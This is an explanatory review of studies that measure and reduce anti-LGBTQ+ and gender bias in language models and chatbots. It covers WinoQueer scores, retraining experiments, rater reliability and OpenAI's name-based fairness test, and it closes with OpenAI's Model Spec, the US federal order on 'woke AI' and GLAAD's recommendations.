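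Developers can try to correct a finished model by retraining it on different text. To find out whether this works, they need to test the model before and after and compare the scores. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) built one such test, *WinoQueer*, from a survey of 295 LGBTQ+ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them. It has 45,540 pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful".

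For each sentence, the researchers added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that both versions share. In an invented example, a model gives "sinful" a probability of 0.0003 after "LGBTQ people are" and 0.0001 after "Heterosexual people are". The sentence about LGBTQ people gets the higher total, so the pair counts as biased. The bias score is

100 × (pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher total) ÷ (all pairs)

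A score of 50 is neutral, meaning the model favors the stereotype and the alternative equally often. The 20 models averaged 66.5, so they favored the stereotype about twice as often as the alternative. Unlike in Hafner and colleagues' test, model size made little difference.

A model can get a neutral score and still be prejudiced. It could rate insults as very likely for everyone, or have strong biases that cancel out. One version of BERT scored 92 on sentences about transgender people and 27 on those about pansexual people, which average out to a moderate-looking total. The score also doesn't measure the size of each preference, so a difference of 1 percent counts as much as a tenfold one.

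### Why tweets worked better than news

Felkner and colleagues retrained 16 of the models twice, once on 118,894 US news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on about 4.3 million tweets. Each set had about 4.1 million sentences. The figures below are from the corrected version of the paper, which fixes a bug in the original evaluation. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's scores for individual models.

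| | Original models | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias score | 66.5 | 57.2 | 49.5 |
| Models scoring below 50 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Average distance from 50 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |

Training on news reduced the average score by 9.3 points, and training on tweets reduced it by 17.0. The corrected paper gives 10.3 and 18.0, but its figures for one model, OPT-350m, don't match that model's scores. One model, BLOOM-560m, got worse after training on news, and its score rose from 65.1 to 73.9.

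The authors' explanation is that tweets include what members of the community write themselves, while news articles are mostly written about them by outsiders. This is plausible because a news report about a hostile law may have to quote the stereotypes behind it, and a model trained on the report learns those words too.

A simpler explanation is that the tweets were probably much more supportive than the news, because the researchers found them by searching for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, which people use to oppose such laws. The researchers also did not check whether the tweets' writers were LGBTQ+. A fairer test would compare supportive tweets by LGBTQ+ people with equally supportive writing by others.

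The advantage of retraining on tweets rather than news is also smaller than the averages suggest. Half of the models ended up below 50, meaning they were now more likely to apply the stereotypes to straight and cisgender people than to LGBTQ+ people. Measured by distance from the neutral score of 50, tweets beat news by less than two points. The paper acknowledges that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means in practice. Retraining also reduced bias against non-binary and asexual people much less than bias against the LGBTQ+ community in general.

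### The German study

Morch and Braun (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the experiment in German. They translated WinoQueer by machine and corrected 64 percent of the sentences, partly because the software had translated "straight" as a direction. They also built new sentence pairs from 430 experiences reported by 103 German-speaking LGBTQ+ people.

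The researchers then retrained eight models on 2,208 posts from the social network Mastodon and on recent articles from *taz*, a left-wing German newspaper. The table gives the bias scores before retraining and the change in points.

| Model | Translated test: before | Translated test: change | German survey test: before | German survey test: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560m | 44.8 | −18.5 | 56.1 | −20.4 |
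| German BERT | 56.4 | +3.0 | 83.0 | −12.7 |
| GPT-2 | 39.2 | +0.1 | 64.1 | −22.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 58.4 | −7.5 | 56.3 | −0.5 |
| OPT-350m | 47.6 | −1.0 | 53.5 | −6.7 |
| XLM-CLM | 45.8 | −1.1 | 62.0 | −23.2 |
| XLM-MLM | 51.6 | +17.2 | 45.0 | −5.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 48.9 | −2.8 | 30.2 | +14.2 |
| Average | 49.3 | −1.3 | 56.3 | −9.6 |

On the translated test, the models were already neutral on average, so there was little overall bias to remove. Retraining moved them further from the neutral score of 50, increasing the average distance from 5 points to more than 8. This holds even if XLM-MLM's change of +17.2 is a mistake, which seems likely because its results for separate identities imply about +7.7. On the survey test, by contrast, XLM-RoBERTa's score rose by 14.2 points, which brought it closer to neutral.

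The averages also hid large differences between groups. On the translated test, BLOOM-560m scored 96.2 for transgender people before retraining and GPT-2 scored 11.8. GPT-2's training data was mainly English, so its low score may result more from weak German than from its level of bias.

Morch and Braun suggest that translated sentences may not trigger stereotypes that people express differently in German. German BERT's results fit this explanation, since it scored 83.0 on the survey test, which uses sentences based on German experiences, and 56.4 on the translations. But the survey test is much smaller, so its results are less stable, especially for rare identities.

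To measure the strength of a preference, they added a second score:

100 × (total for the alternative) ÷ (total for the stereotype + total for the alternative)

This score averaged 52.1 on the survey test before retraining, which makes the models look nearly unbiased, and fell by 5.2 points afterwards. However, a score near 50 can hide a strong preference, because the totals are sums of logarithms and dividing them shrinks large differences. For example, if the stereotyped sentence has a total of −20 and the alternative −22, the score is 52.4, although the shared words are about seven times as probable under the model in the stereotyped sentence.

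### Retraining or an instruction?

A developer who only wants inclusive wording may not need to retrain the model. The developer could add a line to the system prompt instructing the chatbot to call the user "you" and name an organ when the advice depends on it. This takes minutes, and the developer can delete the line if it causes problems. Retraining took Felkner and colleagues between 38 and 288 hours of graphics-processor time per model, even though the models were tiny by current standards.

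An instruction can also name a particular style guide, or let each user choose the wording. Retraining on tweets or newspaper articles gives the developer much less control over what the model learns. The *taz* articles may have changed a model's answers about German politics as well as its stereotypes, but Morch and Braun did not test this. Felkner and colleagues did not test whether their retrained models had become worse at other tasks. Such side effects are worth checking for because Veloso and Schütze's attempt to switch off stereotypes also damaged ordinary knowledge about gender.

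Instructions have side effects too. A chatbot told to avoid "women" may misstate the endometriosis rate by writing "people", or choose a phrase that confuses some readers. It may also follow the instruction in one answer but not the next, much as prompts reduced the labels "addict" and "alcoholic" only inconsistently. An instruction also does not change the model's associations, so the same assumptions can return in a story or a diagnosis that the instruction did not mention.

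An instruction seems the better first choice for changing the wording of a health answer. Retraining makes more sense when a model lacks information about a term or repeatedly invents stereotypes despite instructions. Neither retraining study settles the choice, because both measured the probabilities models assigned to prepared sentences and did not examine answers to users.

### Why one answer can't reveal the cause

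If a chatbot writes "moms" in an answer about labour wards, the word could come from pretraining, post-training, a hidden instruction or the user's question. Outsiders usually can't check which, because companies don't publish their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found no description of harmful-content filters for GPT-4 or Claude, and only a short, general one for Gemma.

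Open models make it easier to trace where a bias comes from. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 3 models and a copy of each model after every training stage. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses these to compare a model's assumptions about gender with its training text. For most of the 15 occupations examined, the sample answers used for post-training referred mainly to men. A researcher could search the same data for "pregnant women" and "pregnant people".

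Comparing training stages also has limits. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested a small OLMo 2 model on CrowS-Pairs, the older paired-sentence test on which Felkner and colleagues based theirs. The score for sexual orientation was 40.9 after training on sample answers, 41.9 after preference training and 40.9 again at the end. These scores fit 38 and 39 biased choices out of 93, so the change may have come from a single pair of sentences. The result is some evidence that the later stages had little effect on this model, but it does not show what effect the sample answers had.

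A stronger method is to swap the training data. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two pretrained models and trained each one separately on its own set of sample answers and on the other's, repeating each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a "90% survival rate" to a "10% mortality rate", models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared sample answers.

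This may not be true of gendered wording, which developers can target directly in post-training. A researcher could test this by writing two sets of sample answers that differ only in whether they use sexed or inclusive wording. Training two pretrained models on each set, with three random seeds, would produce 12 models. The researcher would ask each one the same health questions, with and without an instruction to use inclusive wording, and count the answers that assumed the user's gender.

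Suppose that, without the instruction, model A assumes a gender in 60 percent of answers after training on the sexed set and in 20 percent after training on the inclusive set. For model B, the figures are 55 and 15 percent. Changing the sample answers then makes a difference of 40 points, while changing the pretrained model makes a difference of only 5. If results vary by 5 points between seeds, the difference between the pretrained models could be chance. Repeating the tests with the instruction would show how much a prompt can change the answers after either kind of training.

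Two pretrained models usually differ in design and size as well as in their training text, so this experiment could not show which part of pretraining mattered. Researchers can test the effect of filtering the text separately, because Dodge and colleagues released C4 both with and without the word-list filter. Training two otherwise identical small models on the two versions would show whether deleting those 30 million pages changes how a model writes about gay and lesbian people. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed chatbot, because they can change only the prompt.

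## How far the measurements can be trusted

Researchers have used five main methods to measure bias in chatbot wording. Each can detect faults that the others miss, so two studies of the same chatbot can reach different conclusions even if neither contains a mistake.

| Method | Typical test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Specialists score answers about HIV | Whether an answer meets a named standard | How another panel would have scored it |
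| Sentence probabilities | Compare "a man" and "a woman" after "The person who has testosterone is" | Which wording a model favors, even if users rarely see it | What the finished chatbot writes |
| Matched prompts | Ask about a cold in "a man" and in "a gay man" | Whether one detail changes the answer | Faults that appear in both answers |
| Word counts | Search answers for legal and medical terms | How common a term is in a large set of texts | Whether the term was appropriate |
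| Grading by another model | Have a model look for stereotypes in pairs of answers | Patterns in more text than people could read | Faults the grader doesn't pick up |

Suppose a chatbot tells everyone who asks about cervical screening that it is "for women". Raters using an inclusive style guide would mark the answer down, while raters who agreed with Gribble and colleagues would not. Matched prompts from a man and a woman would show no difference, because both would get the same sentence. A word count would pick up "women" in this answer, but also in an accurate quotation from a law.

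### Two misgendering tests, two results

*Agree to Disagree?* checked whether two of these methods give the same result when they test the same thing. The researchers ran three existing sets of misgendering tests, including Hossain and colleagues', in two forms each on six open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mixtral families. The tests used the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

In the probability form, the model passes if it assigns the sentence a higher probability with the right pronoun in the blank than with any other pronoun. In the writing form, the model is given the text up to the blank and continues it freely. A program then checks the first pronoun the model wrote.

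The two forms gave conflicting results in 20.2 percent of cases, and in 24.2 percent of those with "xe". Two unrelated tests can easily agree about 80 percent of the time, as these forms did. If each passes a model on 90 percent of items at random, they will agree on 82 percent. On Hossain and colleagues' items, the correlation between the two forms was close to zero for almost every model and pronoun.

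The correlation was much higher, between 0.40 and 0.76, on a set of probability items that the researchers built from the models' own sentences. This suggests that part of the problem is the fixed sentences, which the models would rarely produce on their own.

Hafner and colleagues' log probability ratios and the WinoQueer scores also come from fixed sentences. Neither measures pronouns, so the 20 percent figure doesn't apply to them, but it is a good reason not to treat their results as predictions of what a chatbot will write.

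Two of the authors then read 2,400 of the continuations. They found that the program missed wrong pronouns that came later in the text and counted some pronouns as errors when they referred to a different person. Models also often avoided pronouns altogether by repeating the name or occupation. The largest Llama model did this particularly with "xe". Such a text contained no wrong pronouns, so the model passed without showing that it could use "xe".

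Some models wrote that "Elizabeth is a girl" in response to a prompt that gave Elizabeth's pronouns as "he/him/his" and contained nothing to support the claim. A check of pronouns alone can't detect this. Even a human reader can't be sure that it is misgendering, because some people who use "he" call themselves girls or women.

### What 130 answers can establish

Reading the answers avoids these problems, but it takes time, so studies that rely on human readers tend to be small. De Vito and colleagues' experts marked down the wording of 73 of ChatGPT's 130 answers about HIV, or 56.2 percent. With 130 other questions, the figure would have been somewhat different. The usual way to estimate how different is a 95 percent confidence interval, which for a percentage is approximately

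p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of answers. The square root comes to 4.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 47.6 to 64.7 percent. Wilson's method, a refinement that works better for small samples, gives 47.6 to 64.4 percent. The true share could therefore be slightly under half or nearly two thirds.

The experts rated none of the 130 answers openly offensive. The formula above doesn't work for a count of zero, because it gives an interval of zero width. If 2 percent of all such answers were offensive, the chance of finding none in 130 would be 0.98 to the power of 130, or about 7 percent. A rate near 2 percent is therefore still possible, and would mean 20,000 offensive answers in a million.

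Both calculations assume that the 130 questions are a random sample of what people ask ChatGPT about HIV, but three doctors wrote them and decided how many to include on each topic. Only 12 were about testing, and the experts marked down 11 of those answers. If half of all real questions were about testing, and the other half had the same mix of topics as the study, these scores would imply that 72 percent of answers contained a discouraged term, which is well outside the interval. A thousand more questions from the same doctors would narrow the interval but would not solve this problem.

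### Who does the rating

The interval also assumes that every score is correct. The HIV study has only one wording score per answer, so nobody can check this from its scores. Other studies suggest that raters can disagree considerably.

Researchers usually report agreement between raters with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Plain percentages can mislead, because two people who each label 20 percent of answers harmful at random will agree 68 percent of the time.

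*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harm to disabled people, shows how much disagreement between raters can affect a result. Its raters disagreed about whether 143 of 525 answers were harmful, and kappa averaged 0.31. Of the answers they agreed on, 17.5 percent were harmful. A fifth rater then settled the disputed cases, which brought the overall rate to 23.6 percent. The rate would have been 12.8 percent if the fifth rater had found all the disputed answers harmless, and 40 percent if they had found them all harmful.

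People who label texts agree much more easily on whether a text uses the wrong pronoun than on whether it would offend someone. The two authors who checked pronouns for *Agree to Disagree?* gave the same label 96 percent of the time on a shared sample of 200 texts.

One proposed solution is to use raters from the group concerned. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), members of the targeted groups and outsiders rated 6,822 posts for toxicity and disagreed on 27.5 percent of them. Outsiders tended to rate posts about LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than LGBTQ+ raters did. In Scheuerman and colleagues' team, by contrast, cisgender members sometimes missed hostility that transgender members noticed. Outsiders can evidently make mistakes in either direction, so simply raising or lowering their scores would not correct for those mistakes.

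LGBTQ+ raters also disagree among themselves, which complicates Suvarna and colleagues' recommendation to treat the community's own ratings as the standard. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked LGBTQ+ raters about 100 posts containing an anti-gay slur that some gay people have reclaimed. Agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.15. The study had fewer than ten raters for this word, mostly from networks of AI researchers, and reclaimed slurs are probably harder to judge than health advice. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one gay or transgender expert's score as the whole group's opinion.

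Studies would be more useful if they published each rater's scores instead of only the average or the agreed result. Readers could then see whether an answer got a middling score because every rater found it mildly annoying or because one found it insulting and the others didn't mind it.

### How people read gender into a model's text

Ordinary readers also differ when they judge how masculine or feminine a text sounds. For *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri recruited 1,060 US adults in October 2026. Each had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. A hidden instruction set the model's style on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). The participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, rated each chat on the same scale. The table gives five of the seven settings.

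| Instructed style | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine (0) | 1.76 | 1.44 |
| Slightly masculine (2) | 2.27 | 1.40 |
| Neither (3) | 2.73 | 1.30 |
| Slightly feminine (4) | 3.52 | 1.34 |
| Very feminine (6) | 4.27 | 1.49 |

The average ratings followed the instructions, but individual ratings varied widely. If three participants rated three chats in the "neither" style, their average would typically be off by about 0.75 points. This error is almost as large as the gap between "neither" and "slightly feminine", so a panel of three ordinary readers could easily confuse the two. Part of the variation comes from differences between the chats, and trained experts with a style guide might be more consistent.

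Participants rated the "neither" style as slightly masculine on average. Women rated the middle settings as more masculine than men did, although the difference for "neither" was only just statistically significant. Nineteen participants described themselves as non-binary, genderfluid or agender, too few for a separate comparison.

The participants' ratings partly measure their own stereotypes. One participant rated a "very feminine" chat as slightly masculine because the model's knowledge of mixed martial arts made it sound "like my husband or brother". Another took football as a sign of masculinity, then remembered that she, a woman, had watched a game the day before. Fadaei and colleagues don't treat the hidden instruction as the right answer either. A study that used such ratings to prove that a chatbot "writes like a man" would also be partly measuring its raters' stereotypes.

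### OpenAI's test with real chats

Real prompts and an automated grader can make a test much larger. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI used 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had written up to January 2024. They took the first message of each chat and generated new answers as if ChatGPT had stored a typically female or male name for the user. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

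One request in a public collection of chats was "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. How often ChatGPT chose each meaning depended on whether the user's name was Ashley or Anthony, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some". A single example therefore proves little, even when it looks like an obvious stereotype.

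GPT-4o graded the answers in pairs. Its instructions contained both answers but did not reveal which name had produced which. It had to choose whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither was. The final score is

(share of pairs that fit the stereotype) − (share of pairs that reverse it)

The subtraction removes differences due to chance. Suppose ChatGPT suggests education half the time and engineering half the time, whatever the user's name is. In a quarter of pairs, the woman gets education and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse happens. Subtracting one quarter from the other gives the correct score of zero.

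Across a random sample of chats, the score for gender was below 0.1 percent for every model. Scores were higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2 percent and the other models below 1 percent. The researchers found no significant difference between the sexes in the quality of the answers. For four of the models, versions from after the last part of post-training scored roughly 3 to 12 times lower than versions from before it.

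These results depend on GPT-4o being a good judge. In an early version of the test, the instructions stated which group had received which answer, and GPT-4o called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again when the researchers swapped the groups, contradicting its first judgment. Hiding the groups from GPT-4o reduced the problem.

The researchers compared the grades with the average ratings of paid human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender but weaker for race, falling to 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. It was 0.48 for judgments of which answer used simpler language. In one case, GPT-4o graded one of two grammar explanations as simpler with complete certainty, while 55 percent of the human raters chose the other.

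The correlation of 0.86 is encouraging, but it comes from 50 pairs that the researchers chose to cover the whole range of grades. In ordinary chats nearly all pairs would have grades close to zero, and the correlation would probably be lower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama model agreed with the human raters about as well as GPT-4o did, so the result doesn't seem to depend on using an OpenAI model to grade other OpenAI models. Outsiders can't repeat the main analysis because the prompts are private, but OpenAI published the instructions that pass a user's name to the model, so others can run similar tests on their own prompts.

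### What names leave out

A test built on male and female names can't measure how a chatbot treats non-binary users, and a chatbot can't tell from a first name that someone is gay or transgender. The test would treat a transgender woman called Ashley like any other Ashley. It would not show what happens when she mentions that she is transgender, which is where Chang and colleagues and Callihoo and colleagues found problems.

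The method also compares answers only with each other. If ChatGPT told both Ashley and Anthony that everyone with a vagina is a woman, the score would be zero. The fault De Vito and colleagues reported most prominently could therefore occur in every chat without affecting OpenAI's result.

Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's stored name, so they could not detect unequal treatment that results from a person's writing style or choice of topic, which may also differ between men and women. They used only the first message of each conversation, so they would have missed any assumption that appeared only later. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15 percent of chats.

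Newer research suggests that results depend a lot on how a study signals the user's gender. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names with explicit statements of identity and with earlier conversations by men and women. They asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for advice on health, salaries and the law, in cases where the user's gender should make no difference.

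In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results, one favoring men and the other women. A study that used only one signal would have contradicted the majority in 22.6 percent of cases. Names never contradicted the majority for gender, which supports OpenAI's choice of names. But a name can be a weak signal. In the study's section on race, GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3 percent of the time when the prompt stated their race, and at most 35.6 percent of the time when the prompt contained only a typically Black name. A small difference between names may therefore mean only that the model hardly reacted to them.

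Tonneau and colleagues also restricted the answers to "yes", "no" or a number, and tested only two genders. They recommend using several signals that occur in real conversations and reporting the result for each separately. In conversations about pregnancy or HIV, these signals could include a mention of a partner, a pronoun or a past operation.

### Results from models that companies have replaced

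Even a well-designed test measures only the model the researchers used. Many of the best-known findings about chatbot wording come from models that their makers have since replaced.

| Finding | Models | Date of test or model version |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraged terms in answers about HIV | ChatGPT 4 | June 2023 |
| Less explicit support for LGBTQ+ people when users mention a religion | ChatGPT 3.5, Bard | February 2024 |
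| Advice about sperm for a transgender man | Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 |
| Stereotyped pronouns in rewritten messages | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | April 2025 |
| Unnecessary remarks about a user's identity | ChatGPT 5.3 | March 2026 |
| Mostly good scores for tone on sexual health | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 | July 2026 |

Answers can change a great deal between versions. In *HIV Stigma Exists*, ChatGPT 3.5 never mentioned that a user was Asian or Black, while ChatGPT 4.0 did so several times for each group. A report that "ChatGPT" ignores race in HIV advice would have been true of only one version. OpenAI's scores for stories also fell by more than half after GPT-3.5 Turbo. But old results can't simply be scaled down to allow for progress, because a new version may fix one fault and introduce another.

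A study's age matters less if it tested open models, because anyone with a copy of GPT-2 or Llama 3 can repeat Hafner and colleagues' test on exactly the same model. Putting the 130 HIV questions to ChatGPT today would test a different model from the one in the original study.

GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in 2026, covers much of what researchers need to record to make a test repeatable. It applies to tests of bias and to models used as graders. Researchers who follow it report the exact model version and date of access, the settings, the full prompts, any system-wide instructions, whether the model kept any memory between chats, and how people checked the results. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces the checklist's text.

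A product name is not enough to identify the exact model tested. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that the short names developers use to request a model may later refer to something different. Fadaei and colleagues followed the checklist and gave each model's full identifier. The GPT-5.5 identifier includes a date, but the Claude and Mistral identifiers do not. De Vito and colleagues gave only the name "ChatGPT 4" and the dates in June 2023.

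Researchers should report whether they used the consumer app or the programming interface, because the app adds hidden instructions. They should also report whether the chatbot's memory was on, since memory may have caused ChatGPT's misplaced remark about bisexuality in Callihoo and colleagues' test. Because chatbots choose words partly at random, researchers should also say how many times they asked each question.

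Besides the details on a general checklist, researchers testing gendered wording should name the style guide and its edition, describe the raters and give the rule for borderline cases. Kotek and colleagues, for example, published a list of which pronoun changes they counted as errors, so a reader who thinks "Mrs." justifies "she" can recount the results.

Most importantly, researchers should save the complete answers so that new raters can read them after a model has been withdrawn and can no longer be queried. For instance, raters could score the 2023 answers under the 2024 edition of the NIAID guide to find out how many of the 73 would still lose a point.

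## Who sets the rules and who checks the answers

The company that makes a chatbot can change the chatbot's wording for all users. A clinic or government office that builds on the same model can add its own instructions, and a large customer can refuse to buy a model whose answers it dislikes. Campaigners can't change the software themselves, so they try to persuade the companies and organizations that control it.

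### What the companies have written down

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a section on fairness at "root" level, the highest in the document. The model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. When it helps people make decisions, it should not favor anyone because of a protected trait unless the law or the context requires it. In OpenAI's example, the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem gets 5 out of 5 whether the student is called Mike or Maria.

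OpenAI's rule requires what a matched-prompt test checks, and it covers some of the faults that researchers have found. For example, a gay man and another man with the same cold should get the same list of possible illnesses. OpenAI adds that the model shouldn't avoid discussing real differences between groups, so it can still mention doxycycline to a bisexual man who needs it.

Checking whether a chatbot treats users equally doesn't help in choosing a noun. A chatbot that tells every user that cervical screening is "for women" treats users named Mike and Maria identically, but some people would call that wording unfair to a transgender man, while others would call it plain English.

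Under the same edition's guidance on mental health, the model should avoid stigmatising users or "pretending to know what the user is going through". Over four months later, ChatGPT 5.3 told a gay man invented by Callihoo and colleagues that many gay men use humor as a shield, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance. A published rule is good evidence of what a company wants, but the answers users get may not follow it.

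OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. According to Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the company deleted most of its detailed style rules and wants style to follow users' preferences more closely. In principle, one user could get "women" and another "people with ovaries". But most people never state a preference, so the wording they get will still depend on training and any instructions the developer has added.

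Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new edition also has a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). By his account, the model should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. Where possible, it should do this silently or naturally.

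The warning against overgeneralising applies to many of ChatGPT's remarks about gay users. But leaving a user's sexuality unmentioned by default is riskier than it looks. A remark like "especially as a gay man" may annoy the user, but it shows him that the chatbot has taken his sexuality into account. If the chatbot drops a suggestion because of something in its memory and doesn't tell him, he can't object because he doesn't know it happened.

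According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model can take a side on disputed topics when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This would rule out changing the substance of an answer to please a religious user, but it doesn't settle which words are objective. For example, when answering a question about women's sports, the model has to choose what to call the athletes before it can present either side.

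Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same weakness, since hardly anyone thinks Maria deserves a lower mark. An example about whether to write "pregnant women" to someone who hasn't mentioned their gender would be more useful, and would annoy some readers whichever answer OpenAI chose.

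OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) not to use hidden system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Users can't easily check this, because under the 2025 edition of the Model Spec the model keeps the text of these messages private by default. But it should not mislead users about their effects. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't use miles and then answer in kilometres. By the same logic, a chatbot instructed to avoid the word "women" should tell a user who asks for that word that it can't use it.

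Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Character may be a better guide in situations nobody foresaw, but it is harder to audit. Anyone can check whether Maria gets a 5, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a reply on pregnancy showed good judgment.

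### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). His main target is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which he defines to include "transgenderism", a word he leaves undefined. One of his examples is a model that told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

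The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids them from manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order lets companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. A company that tells its model to write "pregnant people" could therefore argue that it complies by disclosing that instruction. The order is still one-sided, because Trump gives no example of a model trained to dismiss gender identity, which would also contain an ideological judgment.

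In December 2025, the White House budget director told agencies how to carry out the order. His guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), never mentions transgender people or DEI, and it ends the second principle at "ideological dogmas", leaving out "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears only in the title of the order. The omission is probably not a change of policy, since Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI, but it leaves federal buyers without a list of forbidden words.

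Instead, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, user guides and the first two items in this table. The other items in the table are optional. The last column gives examples of what each item might reveal about gendered wording.

| Information from the vendor | Must agencies request it? | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Card describing the model, system or data | Yes | Whether the company tested for bias by gender identity |
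| Way for users to report bad answers | Yes | Which words users object to |
| System prompt | No | An instruction to write "people" or "women" |
| Types of output that filters block | No | Whether reclaimed words trigger a refusal |
| Results of bias tests | No | Whether the model helps one political side more |
| Changes made to satisfy other governments | No | Wording adapted to foreign or state rules |

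Because bias tests are optional, a vendor could meet the minimum without any results for transgender users, although cards often include some test scores.

Vought's example of a bias test uses paired prompts on political topics. The two tweets that Gays Against Groomers requested from ChatGPT would make one such pair. A model would pass if it wrote both tweets, refused both, or wrote both with invented statistics. Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when the medical evidence is one-sided, as it is for conversion therapy. A sensible buyer would check paired answers for accuracy as well as balance.

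If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. Neither document defines a violation in terms of specific answers, so a company can't be sure whether "pregnant people" puts a contract at risk. This gives a cautious company a reason to prefer the sexed term, "pregnant women," which it can be fairly sure is safe.

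Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A company that chooses its own test questions could ask about taxes and immigration but not transgender people. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before they extend a contract.

The guidance was in force by 2026. Agencies had until March 11 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory procedures for the whole department. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the memo to them.

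None of this applies directly to the public version of ChatGPT. A company might still change its model for everyone to keep a federal customer, but it may not need to. Vought's list of controls an agency can ask about includes customisable instructions added on top of the vendor's own. An agency that wants sexed wording could use such an instruction without changing the public product.

Laws outside the United States can affect the same model. Britain's Equality Act covers service providers, so a clinic probably still has duties under the Act when a chatbot answers its patients. The Act doesn't list approved terms, and wrongly telling a transgender patient that a service is not for him seems much riskier legally than using a word he dislikes. A vendor that adapted its model to British law might have to disclose this to a US agency, but Vought's memo requires only disclosure.

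### What GLAAD asks for

GLAAD's *Build for Everyone* has five recommendations for companies:

- represent LGBTQ+ people accurately in training data
- check that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, don't discriminate
- keep people in charge of content moderation
- collect and infer less personal information
- involve outside experts and give researchers access

In Partnership on AI's *Building AI Systems That Work For Everyone*, GLAAD's Leanna Garfield suggests that developers start by auditing what their training data contains about LGBTQ+ people, including whether it leans towards stereotypes or describes them as ill. She also wants companies to consult outside groups before launch, pay them, and act on their findings.

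An audit would be worth doing because Ovalle and colleagues found debates and insults in preference data. It would need a standard for "accurate". Psychiatric texts about gender dysphoria discuss distress and diagnosis because that is their subject, and deleting them to improve the balance could leave a model unable to explain a patient's medical record.

The report's evidence is rather old. GLAAD cites a 2024 UNESCO study in which Llama 2 produced negative content about gay people in about 70 percent of cases and GPT-2 in about 60 percent. The quoted outputs begin with phrases such as "The gay person was regarded as", which the researchers probably supplied. Such an opening prompts the model to describe other people's prejudice, so these figures are weak evidence of what a chatbot writes when someone asks for advice.

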